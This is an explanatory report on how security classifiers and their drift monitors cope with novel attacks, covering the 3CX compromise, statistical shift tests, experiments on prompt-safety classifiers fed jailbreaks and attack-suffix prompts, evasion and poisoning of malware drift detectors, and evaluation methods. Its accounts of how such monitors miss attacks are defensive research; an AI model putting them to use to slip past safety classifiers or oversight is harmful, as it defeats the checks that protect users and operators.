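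3CX had checked the app itself by uploading it to VirusTotal, where no antivirus engine flagged it, and "just left it at that", chief executive Nick Galea told CyberScoop in *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. He said security products flagged the app quite often, so the company didn't take the warning very seriously. On 29 March, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the app was malicious and linked the attack to North Korean hackers. By then, Galea thought, hundreds of thousands of people had probably downloaded the update.

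The clean VirusTotal result had little value as a second check because antivirus engines are good at recognising malware that somebody has already analysed, and this malware was new. In the report format, the result belonged under "missing evidence". Watching the app for a few hours might not have settled the matter either, because part of the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, according to Huntress' *3CX VoIP Software Compromise Supply Chain Threats*.

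Nobody had a deadline, and each side expected the other to investigate. Customers waited for 3CX, which referred them to SentinelOne. 3CX's *Security Incident Update* dates the first report from a third party to 29 March, although customers had by then been posting reports on the forum for a week. The exceptions made matters worse because they permanently allowed an app whose safety was still in doubt. An exception that covered only one version of the app and expired after a day would have forced somebody to look again.

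Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes angry customers and blocked call centres after Palo Alto's product stopped an update to 3CX's phone software. Its researchers needed almost a day to work out what the product had detected, and some customers overrode the block in the meantime because it had stopped their phones from working. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but the difficulty it describes is believable. During that day, the researchers had a signed update from a trusted company, no published warning and a block they couldn't yet explain.

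A different default might have made the block less disruptive. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* passed on 3CX's advice to switch to its web app, which needs no installation. If the first alerts had included that advice, call centres could have kept answering the phone while the desktop update stayed in quarantine.

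## Noticing that the whole stream has changed, and updating the tool

When a vendor changes its log format, thousands of inputs may change slightly without any of them scoring above the novelty cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 3.5 and the average novelty score rises from 1.0 to 2.5. No case goes to an analyst, even though the inputs now differ from the data developers used to set the classifier's thresholds. To detect this, operators have to compare many recent inputs with many older ones.

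Operators need the novelty check on single inputs as well as this comparison, because one data theft among 100,000 events barely changes the overall statistics.

### Comparing recent scores with older ones

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. For each possible score x, the software computes the share of scores at or below x in each set, and the test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

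D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

In the sliding-window version, the recent set might hold the last 100 scores. Each new score pushes out the oldest one, and the software computes D again, while the reference set stays fixed. In this made-up example, the scores are attack probabilities:

| Score at or below | Reference set | Last 100 inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 |
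| 0.3 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 90% | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

D is 0.20, assuming that no score between the listed ones has a larger gap.

Whether 0.20 is unusual depends on how much D varies when nothing has changed. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. Textbook significance levels don't help much here because the software repeats the test after every input, which gives it thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In one experiment, the threshold was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500, so the example above would raise an alarm only with the larger set. When the share of inputs from a new source gradually rose to 30%, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller set and in all 10 with the larger one.

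A KS test on scores can't detect a change that doesn't affect the scores. If a new attack family gets the same low attack probabilities as ordinary traffic, D stays low however common the family becomes. Leong tested this with 22 prompts that an attack had altered to fool a particular classifier. A monitor on that classifier's own scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

The test also often misses changes that affect only a small share of the inputs. In Leong's simulation, 20% of the inputs had to come from the new source before the KS test detected the change in at least 80% of streams. Operators can partly address this by monitoring each customer or log source separately. If a customer that supplies 5% of the traffic replaces its software, the change affects 5% of the combined stream but all of that customer's inputs.

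A method called CUSUM adds up small deviations over time and can detect weaker changes. In the same simulation, it took about 930 inputs to detect a new source that supplied 4% of the stream. But Leong's two tests of CUSUM on mixed harmless traffic contradict each other, with a false alarm rate near 100% in one and 6.6% in the other. Real attacks also make up far less than 4% of a typical queue of alerts, so none of these monitors is good at finding a rare new attack.

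### Comparing embeddings and predicted labels

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel test, compares embeddings instead of scores. The kernel is a formula for the similarity of two embeddings x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The test averages these similarities over pairs of inputs:

MMD² = average within the recent set + average within the reference set − 2 × average between the sets

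If all three averages are 0.6, the result is zero. If the average between the sets falls to 0.4 and the others stay at 0.6, the result is 0.4. MMD can therefore detect new inputs that get ordinary scores, provided their embeddings differ.

Leong's MMD monitor raised an alarm in all 120 test streams as soon as it had 100 new inputs. The test was easy because every window after the change contained only new inputs. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10%, depending on the classifier.

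MMD misses any change that the embedding doesn't reflect, such as a new destination address if the classifier never receives addresses. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. Neither test uses correct labels, so both miss concept shift when the inputs look the same as before.

A third test counts predicted labels. Suppose phishing normally makes up 10 of every 50 alerts and now makes up 20, though each phishing email looks the same as before. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the labels:

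(20 − 10)² / 10 + (30 − 40)² / 40 = 12.5

With two labels, chance alone gives more than about 3.8 in only 5% of windows, so 12.5 is strong evidence of a change.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar et al., 2026) compared this test with others on language models that choose from a fixed list of answers. This test detected 95% or 99% of changes in how common each label was, depending on the model, while monitors of confidence or distance detected at most 1%. The inputs were mostly news articles, exam questions and customer requests, and none were security data. The reason for the difference should still apply to security tools. More phishing doesn't make the classifier less confident if it recognises phishing well. A KS test on the attack probability would probably detect the change too, because more attacks mean more high scores.

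### Leong's 800 test runs

Leong's main experiment monitored four classifiers that label chatbot prompts as harmful or harmless. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
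- harmful prompts rewritten in a mixture of languages
- long texts with a harmful passage inside
- jailbreaks from public collections, meaning prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules
- harmful prompts with a string of attack characters at the end

With two window sizes and 20 repetitions of each combination, there were 800 runs. Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a switch. The KS monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs. Its failures were all false alarms, either before the switch or on the matching stream. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 inputs.

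The detection delay varied with both the classifier and the type of prompt. DeBERTa's monitor needed 28 inputs to detect paraphrased prompts, and ShieldGemma's needed 86. For prompts with attack characters, ShieldGemma's monitor was faster, needing 28 inputs to DeBERTa's 37. An operator who replaces the classifier should therefore measure the monitor's delays again.

These shifts were artificial and very large, because the prompts switched all at once from harmless to mostly harmful. Leong did not measure whether the classifiers became less accurate. A classifier that correctly gives high scores to a wave of harmful prompts also triggers the alarm, so 86.8% is the rate at which the monitor detected changes in scores, not classifier failures. The software also cut each long text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two-thirds of them, so the monitor was often reacting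 only to the harmless text around it.

False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. Between 2.0% and 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams triggered one, depending on the classifier. If the same rates held, a SOC with 100,000 events a day (200 such streams) would get 4 to 19 false alarms daily. Operators should set the threshold using streams of the same length as those they plan to monitor.

Leong calibrated DeBERTa's monitor on one collection of harmless prompts, then tested it on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on this mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. A SOC's reference data should likewise include ordinary irregularities, such as the monthly patch day and the end of the financial year.

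The reference data also go out of date. Leong recommends a rolling reference set for long deployments, but if the reference set changes with the traffic, a slow enough change never triggers an alarm. An operator could also keep a fixed set from the last time the team tested the classifier, and compare recent traffic with both.

### A correction that silently does nothing

Conformal prediction guarantees its error rate only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. After a stream alarm, an operator can try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to those calibration cases that look most like the new inputs:

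weight of case x = how common x is in the new stream / how common x is in the old data

A case that is three times as common in the new stream as in the old one gets a weight of 3. The software then sets the cut-off so that 90% of the total weight, instead of 90% of the cases, lies at or below it.

Nobody knows these frequencies, so the software has to estimate them. Leong trained a small classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones and converted its probabilities into weights, limited to between 0.1 and 10. This failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings contain 768 to 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred examples, the small classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It then gave every calibration case almost no chance of being new, so every case got the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights lead to nearly the same cut-off as no weights.

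The software raised no error, and a common check, the effective sample size, looked good. It is calculated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), and people usually want it to be high because a low value means a few cases dominate the result. Here it was about 300 out of 300 because the weights were all the same, but a maximum value is a warning sign after a real shift.

On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's label coverage, the share of cases in which the returned set includes the correct label, fell from 89% to 17.5%. Reweighting added only 1.5 percentage points. For DeBERTa, where the weights did not collapse, reweighting raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%, still below the 90% target.

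Leong partly repaired the method by first compressing each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Leong measured the improvement only on the jailbreak prompts, where label coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong did not record how often the tool abstained. A tool with two labels can reach 100% label coverage by always returning both, so some of the gain may have come from more abstention.

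Switching to a stricter confidence threshold after an alarm is simpler, but it isn't reliable either. When Saeed and colleagues did this on exam questions, the share of streams that exceeded a 10% error target fell from 98% to 44% with their smaller model. On another dataset, the share rose from 20% to 38%. To know the error rate after a shift, an operator has to label some of the new cases.

### From an abstained case to a new version

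Suppose an analyst confirms that the regular transfers to an unknown address were a data theft. The case can improve the tool in several steps:

1. The analyst records the correct label, the evidence and the time of the activity. False flags need labels too, since a confirmed backup is an example of harmless traffic that the tool didn't recognise.
2. The team decides what to change. One theft is too little for a new class, so the team may write a rule for that address and keep the case until there are more like it. If the case turns out to be a variant of a known family, it can join that family's training examples.
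3. Developers retrain the classifier, with a new "data theft" class once they have enough cases.
4. They refit the temperature, the novelty and conformal cut-offs and the reference set for the stream monitor, using labelled cases that they kept out of training. Retraining changes the logits and embeddings, so a distance of 3.5 no longer means the same thing.
5. They test the new version on recent and older cases before releasing it, and keep the old version so that they can go back.

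The cases a tool abstains on are unusual by selection, so developers shouldn't use them alone for the fourth step. A novelty cut-off set only on files the tool has already flagged will be much too high. Developers also need labels for a random sample of the cases the tool handled itself, which can reveal some of its confident mistakes.

### A monthly budget for labels

In active learning, the tool selects which new cases people should label. In malware detection, this is typically done monthly. The tool scores all the new files, experts label the 50 or 400 with the least certain scores, and developers retrain the tool with those labels added. *Trident* (2026) describes active learning as the main technique against drift in malware detection, but notes that relying on experts makes it costly and slow.

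More labels help, but with diminishing returns. *CITADEL* (2025), a system for detecting Android malware, reached an F1 of 90.2% with 50 labels a month and 93.5% with 400. On a harder dataset, the same increase raised F1 from 72.8% to 82.7%. Even with 400 labels a month, it missed 24% of the malware in that dataset, compared with 31% for the method of Chen, Ding and Wagner described earlier.

Training the tool on its own confident guesses, known as pseudo-labels, can reduce the need for expert labels. Alam and colleagues, who propose such a method, report that it can delay the effects of drift but that real labels may eventually become necessary. They also tested combining it with 50 expert labels a month.

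Retraining on the tool's own confident labels risks the self-poisoning mentioned earlier, because a data theft labelled "benign, 99%" looks like an ideal training example. Active learning won't necessarily correct this, because it usually sends experts the least confident cases, so they may never see the confident mistake. Some of the cases sent to experts for labelling should therefore be chosen for their high novelty score, whatever their confidence, and some at random.

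### Learning to label and abstain together

Most systems train a classifier first and choose an abstention rule afterwards. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one model to classify and abstain, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. For each Android app, the model chooses "benign", "malware" or "reject", and rejected apps go to an expert.

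Correct labels earn a reward and wrong ones an equal penalty. The stakes are ten times as high for malware, which makes up about a tenth of the apps, and they grow for more recent apps so that the model pays more attention to current malware. The reward for rejecting an app depends on what the model would otherwise have answered. For malware from two months after the first training app, before any fixed cost for rejection, the rewards are:

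| | Model would have been right | Model would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give that label | +10 | −10 |
| Reject | −100 | +1 |
| Give the opposite label | −10 | +10 |

As written, these rewards never make rejection the best action, because the opposite label always scores higher. In McFadden and colleagues' preprint (2025), the model still rejected an average of 80 to 655 apps a month with no fixed cost, depending on the data. The rejections may come more from imperfect training than from a learned balance of costs, so it is hard to predict what changing the costs would do.

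McFadden and colleagues tested the model on apps from 2014 to 2018 and from 2021 to 2023, training on the first year of each period. They measured F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the later months. In the published paper, the model still beat the best comparison model by an average of 8.66 points without the reject option and 10.90 points with it. The preprint's averages differ somewhat, but its breakdown by setting shows that the model did not always score highest. With 400 expert labels a month and no rejections, it scored 8.2 points below the best comparison model on the older apps when using the more detailed features.

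The preprint also shows that a tool that learns only from the cases it rejects can end up with too little new data. With a high penalty for rejection, the model rejected fewer than three of the older apps a month and scored 53.7. When experts also labeled the apps it was least certain about, for a total of 400 a month, its score rose to 71.6. An overconfident tool rejects the fewest cases, so operators should decide in advance how many cases experts will label instead of letting the number of rejections determine it.

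### Deciding whether to release an update

More training data can make a tool worse, for instance at recognising older attacks. Saeed and colleagues' system therefore tests each update before release. It compares the old and new versions on 80 labelled cases from the new source and counts only the cases that just one version gets right. Suppose the new version alone is right on 12 cases and the old version alone is right on 4. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would have a probability of about 4%. The system accepts an update if this probability is below 10% and accuracy on older data has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points.

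With a small language model, the release test accepted all the useful updates and rejected the one that taught the model nothing new. The model's final average accuracy was 70.5%, against 68.1% for the best alternative. Most of that gain came from the training method, which includes replaying older examples. Removing the release test lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 points. With a larger model, the test rejected a useful update in all three repetitions because 80 cases were too few to confirm a small gain. That model finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the alternatives.

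New attack families would make this harder because they often have only a handful of examples. With three test files, a new version would fail even if it got all three right and the old one got all three wrong, because three wins in a row would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. The 5-point allowance is also too generous for a security tool. A version that stops detecting one rare family may lose less than 0.1 points of overall accuracy, so developers should check missed attacks separately for each important family.

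Saeed and colleagues also set new abstention thresholds after each update, using 160 labelled cases per source. In the run they report for the smaller model, the error rate on the original kind of data was 11.6%, above the 10% target. For the customer requests, no threshold passed, so the model abstained on all of them, which is safe but leaves people to do all the work for that source.

### Attacks on the drift detector and the training data

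Malware authors can try to get past the drift detector as well as the classifier. *Trident* cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks against the classifier and drift detector together. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the drift detector left it out of the files for analysts to review, typically the 500 most unusual. Those 500 were about 8% of the files in one dataset and 12% in the other, which is a generous share to review.

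Attacks that worked well against the classifier alone did not always work against the classifier and drift detector together. When CADE was the drift detector, larger changes to a file could backfire by making it look less like known harmless software. Transcendent reacted differently in these tests because it used the file's distance from a decision boundary. Like an ordinary confidence score, that distance can be large even for a file unlike any training data.

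They also studied attackers who plant altered harmless files in the data defenders later use for retraining. The files have correct labels, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the attack. Planting more of these files sometimes made the attack less successful overall, again because the drift detector started to treat them as unusual.

A drift detector makes some attacks harder, but these results don't justify relying on it to stop them. Some attacks in the study still worked even though the attackers had only partial knowledge, and better-informed attackers might do more. A vendor that tests how well its classifier resists evasion should repeat the test with the drift detector and a realistic review limit in place.

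Developers also need to protect the retraining data. They can record where each file came from, limit how many files any one source contributes, and keep a test set that outsiders can't add to. If a new version accepts files that the old one flagged, developers should find out which training files caused the change before releasing the new version.

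## Testing whether a tool recognises its limits

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled data, training on perhaps 80% of it and counting the errors on the rest. This random split shows whether the classifier has learned anything beyond its training examples, but it almost never shows how the classifier treats a new attack. If a malware family has five files, the chance that all five end up in the test set is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. For a family of ten, it is about one in ten million. Nearly every family in the test set therefore also has files in the training data, some of them almost identical to the test files.

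Shuffling also mixes up the dates. A classifier trained on files from December and tested on files from the previous January has information no real scanner could have had in January.

### Splitting by date

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that unrealistic tests had inflated the published results for Android malware classifiers, some of which had F1 scores as high as 0.99. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. It tested Drebin, a linear classifier that adds up weighted features such as permissions and function calls, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. When the apps were split randomly into training and test sets, the two classifiers had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from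 the next four years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36.

Kan and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by function names that Android introduced later.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share that the tool will meet in use.

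The third rule can matter as much as the first. In one time-ordered test, Drebin's F1 was 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were. The classifier and the malware were the same in both cases, but the second had fewer harmless apps that could cause false alarms.

To summarise a long test in one number, Kan and colleagues use the area under time (AUT), which averages the F1 of each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results:

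AUT = [(F₁ + F₂)/2 + (F₂ + F₃)/2 + … + (F_{N−1} + F_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Here F₁ to F_N are the F1 scores in months 1 to N. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over 48 months, 0.75 over the first three months and 0.14 over the last three. The 0.75 figure is the relevant one for an operator who retrains every quarter.

The length of the test can also change which tool scores higher. After two years, DeepDrebin was ahead of Drebin, by 0.64 to 0.61, which was consistent with an earlier finding that neural networks lose less performance over time. After four years, the two were about level, with DeepDrebin at 0.49 and Drebin at 0.50.

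Splitting the data by date imitates real use most closely, because new attacks and harmless updates appear in their real proportions. But it covers only one sequence of past events, in which the attackers weren't trying to get past this particular tool. If F1 falls in March, the split also doesn't show whether the cause was, for example, a new malware family or a system update. A company's own data may contain only one or two new families, which is too few for a reliable measurement.

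### Leaving out a whole family

In the second design, developers remove every example of one attack family, train the tool without it and test the tool on the removed examples. They then repeat this for each family. They must also keep those examples out of the data used to choose features and set thresholds, or the tool will have been tuned to an attack that is supposed to be unfamiliar.

This test directly imitates the tenth attack family and gives a separate result for each family rather than an average. Results can vary widely. With VX-One, the same threshold led to abstention on nearly all withheld flows in one dataset but fewer than a fifth in another.

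However, a withheld family is already known, so developers may have designed the features with it in mind, and close relatives may remain in the training data under other names. The test also doesn't measure how often new attacks arrive or how the tool handles harmless updates. It may not work at all for language models, because their original training data could include descriptions of the attack. Attacks that first appeared after that data ends are a better test for these models.

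Developers can combine the designs by training on older data without the family and testing on newer data that includes it.

Tran, Said and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, built a benchmark that comes close to leaving out families. Their classifiers read each app as a graph of which functions call which, and sort it into five equally common classes: benign apps and four kinds of malware, such as adware and trojans. The new test set keeps these broad classes but replaces the specific malware in them. (Tran and colleagues call the broad classes "families" and the specific malware "types", while most of the research described here would call the specific malware a family.)

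The most accurate ordinary classifier fell from 93.5% to 48.2%, where guessing would get 20%. Adding information about what each function does, including numerical summaries of its code produced by a language model, raised the best result to about 62% before any adaptation to the new data.

A second test set contains classes that were absent from training, but Tran and colleagues scored it only after adapting the classifiers with labelled examples from it. Ordinary fine-tuning then gave at least 94.8% accuracy, which shows that the classifiers can learn the new classes but not how they would handle them before fine-tuning. The benchmark also measures only accuracy, so calling adware a trojan counts as much as calling it benign, and abstaining on every app a tool would misclassify does not raise its score.

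### Risk-coverage curves

Testers need a measure that does give credit for abstaining on the right cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. To draw it, a tester sorts the predictions from most to least confident and computes the error rate for the first one, the first two and so on. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates:

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

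Here r_k is the share of wrong labels among the k most confident predictions. In this made-up example, two tools each label ten alerts and get two wrong.

| Coverage | Tool A's next label | Tool A's risk | Tool B's next label | Tool B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right | 0% | Wrong | 100% |
| 20% | Right | 0% | Right | 50% |
| 30% | Right | 0% | Right | 33% |
| 40% | Right | 0% | Wrong | 50% |
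| 50% | Right | 0% | Right | 40% |
| 60% | Right | 0% | Right | 33% |
| 70% | Right | 0% | Right | 29% |
| 80% | Wrong | 13% | Right | 25% |
| 90% | Right | 11% | Right | 22% |
| 100% | Wrong | 20% | Right | 20% |

Both tools are 80% accurate, but tool A's AURC is 4.4% and tool B's is 40%. An operator could let tool A handle its seven most confident alerts without error. With tool B, abstaining on the least confident alerts raises the error rate on the rest.

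AURC also depends on the overall error rate, so the two need to be read together. If the confidence scores contained no information, the order would be random and the expected risk would be 20% at every level of coverage, so the AURC would also be about 20%. Tool B's scores do worse than random order, while tool A comes close to the best possible AURC of 3.1%, which requires both errors to come last.

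### Why a high AUC can mislead

Vendors and researchers often describe a novelty flag by its AUC (or AUROC). AUC stays the same however rare attacks are, so it doesn't show how their rarity affects analysts' workload.

In the earlier example of a SOC with 100,000 events a day and 20 new attacks, a flag with an AUC of 0.99 would on average rank about 1,000 ordinary events (1%) above each new attack. If the 20 new attacks were among only 120 events, the same AUC would on average put one ordinary event above each.

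The AUC also averages over the whole queue, most of which nobody will review. One flag might rank 16 of the 20 attacks at the top and the other four below 5,000 harmless events. Another might rank all 20 below 1,000 harmless events. Both have an AUC of 0.99, but a team that can review 250 cases a day would find 16 attacks with the first flag and none with the second. The buyer should therefore ask how many new attacks the flag finds among the cases the team can review.

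### The AURORA study

Herzog and colleagues built a test framework called AURORA to find out whether real malware classifiers rank their errors well once the malware starts to change. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they apply it to four systems: Drebin, DeepDrebin, a version of CADE with a neural classifier, and HCC (the pseudo-loss method by Chen, Ding and Wagner). They test CADE and HCC both with each system's own novelty score and with ordinary softmax confidence.

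The three datasets are APIGraph (apps from 2012 to 2018), Transcendent (2014 to 2018) and AndroZoo (2019 to 2021), each with about nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The test imitates the way a company might run a scanner:

1. The classifier trains on the first year, with correct labels for every app.
2. Each month, it classifies the new apps. Experts label the 50, 100, 200 or 400 that it is least sure about, and the classifier trains again.
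3. A simulation then adds abstention. It sets a threshold on the unlabelled scores from earlier months, chosen to reject a planned number of apps, and keeps the threshold fixed for the month.

Herzog and colleagues used the first six months after the training year to choose settings and left those months out of the results. They ran everything five times with different random seeds.

#### Similar F1, different ranking

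On APIGraph with 400 labels a month, CADE had an F1 of 89% and DeepDrebin had 93%. Their AURCs were much further apart, at 1.9 for CADE's distance score and 0.3 for DeepDrebin's softmax confidence (apparently in per cent).

A rough calculation suggests that CADE's distance score ranked its errors hardly better than chance. If a tenth of the apps are malicious and CADE finds 80% to 90% of them, an F1 of 89% means that it mislabels about 2% of all apps. Ranking the apps at random would then give an AURC of about 2%. DeepDrebin mislabelled perhaps 1.3% of the apps, and its AURC was far below the 1.3% that random ranking would give.

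This fits the earlier finding that many of CADE's errors lie near its class centres, where the distance score is low. A simple network using CADE's embeddings and softmax confidence ranked errors better on some datasets, though softmax gave high confidence to many of the wrong labels.

A tool can get a low AURC while abstaining on most of the malware, because most apps are harmless and labelling the easy ones correctly keeps its error rate low. Herzog and colleagues therefore also computed the area with 1 − F1 as the risk. On AndroZoo with 200 labels a month, HCC with softmax confidence had a good ordinary AURC of 1.0 but scored 55.1 on the F1 version, where lower is also better. DeepDrebin, trained on a reduced first year, scored 0.8 on the ordinary version and 6.9 on the F1 version.

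The simple network was also much faster. On the Transcendent dataset, DeepDrebin took about 20 minutes in total, HCC took 8.8 hours and CADE took 15.9 to 28.8 hours. HCC also requires a family label for each malicious app, while DeepDrebin only requires labels for whether apps are malicious.

DeepDrebin did not always perform best. When it trained on the whole first year of AndroZoo, its F1 was only 54% to 71%, depending on the number of monthly labels, while HCC reached 85%. Cutting the first year to 4,800 randomly chosen apps raised DeepDrebin's F1 by 14 to 22 points, possibly because outdated examples then had less influence. When DeepDrebin and HCC both used the smaller training set and softmax confidence, no other system beat either of them on every main measure, averaged over the datasets. These results suggest that the more resource-intensive methods have not yet been shown to justify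 the extra resources.

#### Did abstention help, and did it follow the plan?

Two measures describe how abstention worked from month to month. Benefit frequency is the share of months in which F1 was higher with abstention than without it. Rejection bias is the average number of rejections above or below the plan.

On the Transcendent dataset with a plan of 50 rejections a month, Drebin and CADE with softmax confidence had similar F1 scores of 71% and 69%. Abstention helped Drebin in 89% of months and CADE in 1%. Drebin rejected an average of 14 fewer apps than planned, while CADE rejected 514 more, or about 564 a month. With a plan of 400, CADE rejected 3,375 more than planned, so a SOC staffed for 400 cases would have received more than nine times that number.

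A low benefit frequency doesn't always mean abstention did harm. With its own distance score and a plan of 50, CADE appears to have rejected no apps on APIGraph, so its benefit frequency had to be 0%.

Some of this instability may come from the test procedure. The classifier is retrained every month, which can change the scale of its scores, but the threshold is set from scores that earlier versions produced. An operator could avoid this by rescoring last month's apps with the new version and setting the threshold from those scores, which requires no labels.

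The study is also limited to four systems that use the same kind of Android features. It left out the Transcendent method (one of the datasets has the same name), so it doesn't show how conformal evaluation would have compared. Each system chose its own apps for labelling, so their training data differed and the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of their scores. The description of one result also conflicts with the table. If 40% of CADE's most confident fifth of labels were wrong on the Transcendent dataset, its AURC would have to be at least 13%, but the table gives 6.4.

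### Faults in the benchmarks

Some test data, such as the mixed version of CIC-IDS2017, is too easy to show any difference between tools. The few apparent errors on such a dataset may well be mistakes in the labels.

Wrong labels distort AURC most when they affect confident predictions. In the example with ten alerts, suppose tool A's most confident answer is right but the benchmark label is wrong. Tool A's measured AURC then rises from 4.4% to 34%. The effect is much smaller with thousands of alerts, but testers should still check the most confident errors by hand before counting them against the tool.

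As in EMBER2024, the rule for assigning labels can remove the hardest cases. Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, which made up about 9% of their source collection. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, since nobody knows the correct labels for those apps. But a careful tool might abstain on such apps, so a tester could run them separately and count how many get a confident label.

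Another problem with public benchmarks is that a language model's training data may include the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on unseen data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with models that process images and text. Buyers of security tools will therefore need their own unseen test cases for now.

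### A test plan for buyers and operators

In NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn that AI can give confident but incorrect answers, and advise organisations to keep evaluating whether AI defence tools are mature enough for their needs. NIST is reviewing comments on the draft, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, which now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

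ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer draft, from August 2026, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The method covers statistical classifiers as well as language models and agents, and NIST (2026) invited procurement specialists to comment on it. Because the method is general, the operator still has to supply the security cases.

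Before the test, the buyer should freeze the tool's version and all its thresholds. The buyer must also run the tool with the same settings on a few days of ordinary traffic, because a tool that abstains on everything would pass most of the tests below. The buyer should require figures for coverage, selective risk and the share of attacks missed on that traffic.

| Test | What to run | Numbers to demand |
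|---|---|---|
| Withheld attack types | 60 separate attacks of types that were not in the training data | How many the tool closed as harmless, escalated, or named as a known attack |
| Harmless new software | 500 programs and updates released after training | Shares blocked and escalated, and the analyst hours this means per day |
| Missing logs | 50 old attacks, once with full logs and once without the decisive source | Attacks that the tool escalated with the logs but closed without them |
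| Broken files | 100 locked archives, cut-off files, oversized files and unsupported formats | Files reported as clean, and the share of the rest with the correct reason |
| Surge of unfamiliar inputs | A normal day plus 5,000 strange but harmless files and 20 of the withheld attacks | Attacks that reach an analyst before the deadline, the longest wait, and files released without review |

A buyer usually can't retrain a vendor's model to leave out certain attacks. Instead, the vendor can state in writing when the training data ends, and the buyer can test the tool on attack types that first appeared later. Or the vendor can train a copy of the model without an attack family that the buyer picks.

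If the tool closes none of 60 test attacks as harmless, the buyer can be about 95% confident that it would close fewer than 5% of similar attacks. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attacks, again with none closed as harmless. The attacks also have to be separate, since 60 files from one malware family are closer to one case than to 60. For language models, NIST AI 800-3 describes statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty of benchmark scores.

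The percentage of new software that a tool escalates is only meaningful alongside the company's own volume. If 300 new program versions arrive each day and the tool escalates 10% of them, analysts get 30 extra cases, which take a little over an hour to review at 25 cases an hour. If it escalated 50%, the review would take six hours, and the company would probably switch the flag off.

**Missing logs.** The buyer should test the tool with a log source disconnected, with it connected but empty, and with one of its fields renamed. A tool may detect the first problem and miss the other two. It should close no attacks only because a log is missing, and its output should name the missing log.

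**Broken files** should never come back as "clean". If the tool is built on a language model, the buyer can add cases with a token limit too low for a complete answer, and these should come back as "not scored".

The buyer should also run the 20 attacks from the surge test on a normal day, for comparison. If 17 reach an analyst in time on the normal day and only five do during the surge, the problem is the queue rules, not the novelty score. The buyer should also check that the tool keeps its holds and restrictions in place while the queue is full.

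The operator should repeat the tests after every major update, with some new cases each time so that the vendor can't tune the tool to the old ones. Between updates, the operator can label a random sample of the tool's decisions each month to keep the risk-coverage curve current. Comparing the monthly number of rejections with the planned number requires no labels, and would have revealed CADE's overshoot in the first month it happened.
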